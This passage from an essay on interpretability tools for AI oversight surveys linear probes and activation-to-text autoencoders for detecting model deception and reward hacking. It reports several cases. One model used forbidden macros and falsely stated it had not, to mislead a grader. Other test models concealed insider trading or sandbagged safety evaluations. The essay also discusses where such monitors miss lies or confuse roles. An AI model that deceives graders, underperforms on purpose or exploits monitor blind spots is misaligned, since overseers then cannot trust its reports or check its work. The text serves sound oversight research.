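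Feng, Russell and Steinhardt trained the method on simple template sentences. It also worked when they rewrote the passages as short stories or translated them into Spanish. In three other tests, a prompt injection, a hidden trigger from training or gender bias made the model answer questions incorrectly. The propositions that the method extracted still matched the passage, which suggests that the model had represented the facts but did not use them in its answer.

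Tang and colleagues found that even Llama-3.1-70B does not store the contents of all seven boxes in the activation at the final token, so a probe that reads only that token cannot recover them all. Propositional probes read many tokens and can detect each fact where the passage states it, though they may miss later changes if the model does not update its record.

The propositions about Greg and Laura are easier to decode than those about consent. Only a person can have an occupation, so it is enough to know that "Greg" and "nurse" belong together. But if Ana consents to Ben's entry, knowing that "Ana" and "Ben" belong together does not show who consented. A similarity score is normally the same in both directions, so the method would also need probes for the roles of consenter and recipient.

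With those additions, an ordinary program could check the matching condition. One linear probe could pick the owner from a list of people, another could pick the consenter, and the program could compare the two names. This would work even if the network had never compared them and no single linear probe could detect valid consent. Claim 3 is therefore too broad, because oversight can combine several linear probes. The result would show what follows from the facts the model represents, but not whether the model considered the owner's consent before acting.

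### Probes for deception

Deception is a relation between a deceiver, a person deceived and a proposition. Lying also depends on how a model's assertion compares with what the model represents as true. This comparison has the same form as matching the owner with the person who consented, so a linear probe can detect lying only if the network has already made the comparison or if the probe uses a cue that tends to accompany lying.

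In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. One training set placed each true statement after an instruction to be honest and again after an instruction to be dishonest. Another used short role-playing scenarios. The tests were more realistic and included cases in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation.

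The probe scored a deceptive response higher than an honest one with a probability between 0.96 and 0.999, depending on the test. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of unrelated chats, it detected 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses. The researchers considered the method promising but not yet good enough to be a robust defence.

These results count against a strong version of claim 3, because a linear probe detected most violations of an important norm. But the probe may have learned to detect something like "this speaker is being dishonest", rather than a mismatch between what the model asserts and what it represents as true. In the training set with honest and dishonest instructions, the statements were the same in both groups and all true, so only the effect of the instruction could separate the groups.

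That may be enough for this kind of monitoring. The probe reads the model's own responses, so the possible deceiver is always the model and the person deceived is usually the user. When the roles never change, we can treat dishonesty as an attribute of the response, just as we can treat a duty always owed to Sylvia as an ordinary duty.

The probe could still mistake someone else's deception for the model's own. For example, if a user shows the model a swindler's message and the model correctly explains how the swindler hopes to deceive the user, the explanation is honest but contains many ideas connected with deception. The 1 percent false alarm rate came from chats unrelated to deception, so it does not measure how often the probe would flag such a response. A more demanding control would use honest responses about deception by a third person or by the user.

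A later benchmark also suggests that lie detectors often rely on signs of dishonesty in the text. In *Liars' Bench*, Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues collected 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models. Existing methods, including linear probes, systematically missed certain kinds of lies. They had particular trouble when the transcript alone did not show whether the model had lied, so that a detector had to use the model's own information about what is true. The failures do not show whether the models had compared their statements with that information in a form that the probes missed.

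Probes can also target other misconduct by the model, such as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task as intended. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and the company built probes that detect it in real time. Here too the suspect is always the model, so the probe may not need to identify who is cheating.

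### Translating activations into sentences

Sentences can express roles that a list of words leaves out. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to explain an activation in text and a second to reconstruct the activation from that explanation alone. Training rewards the first model for explanations that let the second reconstruct the activation accurately.

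The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is the same as R², so 1 means a perfect reconstruction. Training both models on summaries of texts first brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4, and further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Some of the resulting explanations describe complete relations. During testing, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros (short instructions that stand for longer pieces of code). It used one anyway and added a line stating that it had not. The explanations described this line as a way to mislead whoever was grading the task. They therefore identified who was trying to mislead whom, which a list containing "mislead" and "grader" would not.

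In another case, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem using a code-running tool rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. Although the explanations were whole sentences, the researchers still had to consider where in the transcript they appeared.

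The explanations also contain false statements about the text the model read. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a source the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations were more reliable about a passage's general theme than about names, quotations and other details. Who did what to whom is usually a detail, so explanations may be least reliable about the information that distinguishes two role-swapped sentences.

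The training method could contribute to this problem. If swapping the deceiver and the victim affects only 1 percent of the variance in the activations, describing their roles correctly could raise the FVE by at most about 0.01, though the difference might matter a great deal to an overseer. An explanation could therefore receive most of the reward by mentioning the right people and topic, even if it got the roles wrong.

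One set of false alarms seems to involve this kind of confusion. The researchers used the explanations to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 thought it was being evaluated. Among 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, they found two apparent cases. Both conversations were about evaluations, but the model was helping to design one rather than taking one. The mistake could have come from the explanations or from the separate model that graded them.

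Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some ways to identify more reliable statements. True statements were more likely than false ones to appear in the explanations for several nearby tokens. Deleting a true statement also tended to worsen the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy to be used to verify individual statements.

A similar method could directly test whether explanations capture roles. Researchers could take an explanation such as "the model plans to deceive the user", swap "model" and "user", and reconstruct the activation from both versions. If the original wording gave a better reconstruction across many examples, the explanations would contain usable information about roles. Researchers should also check whether the explanations assign roles correctly for pairs of passages with the roles swapped, because a false explanation can still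 give a good reconstruction.

Interest in these methods has grown because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, which leaves less for an overseer to find in its written reasoning. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations.
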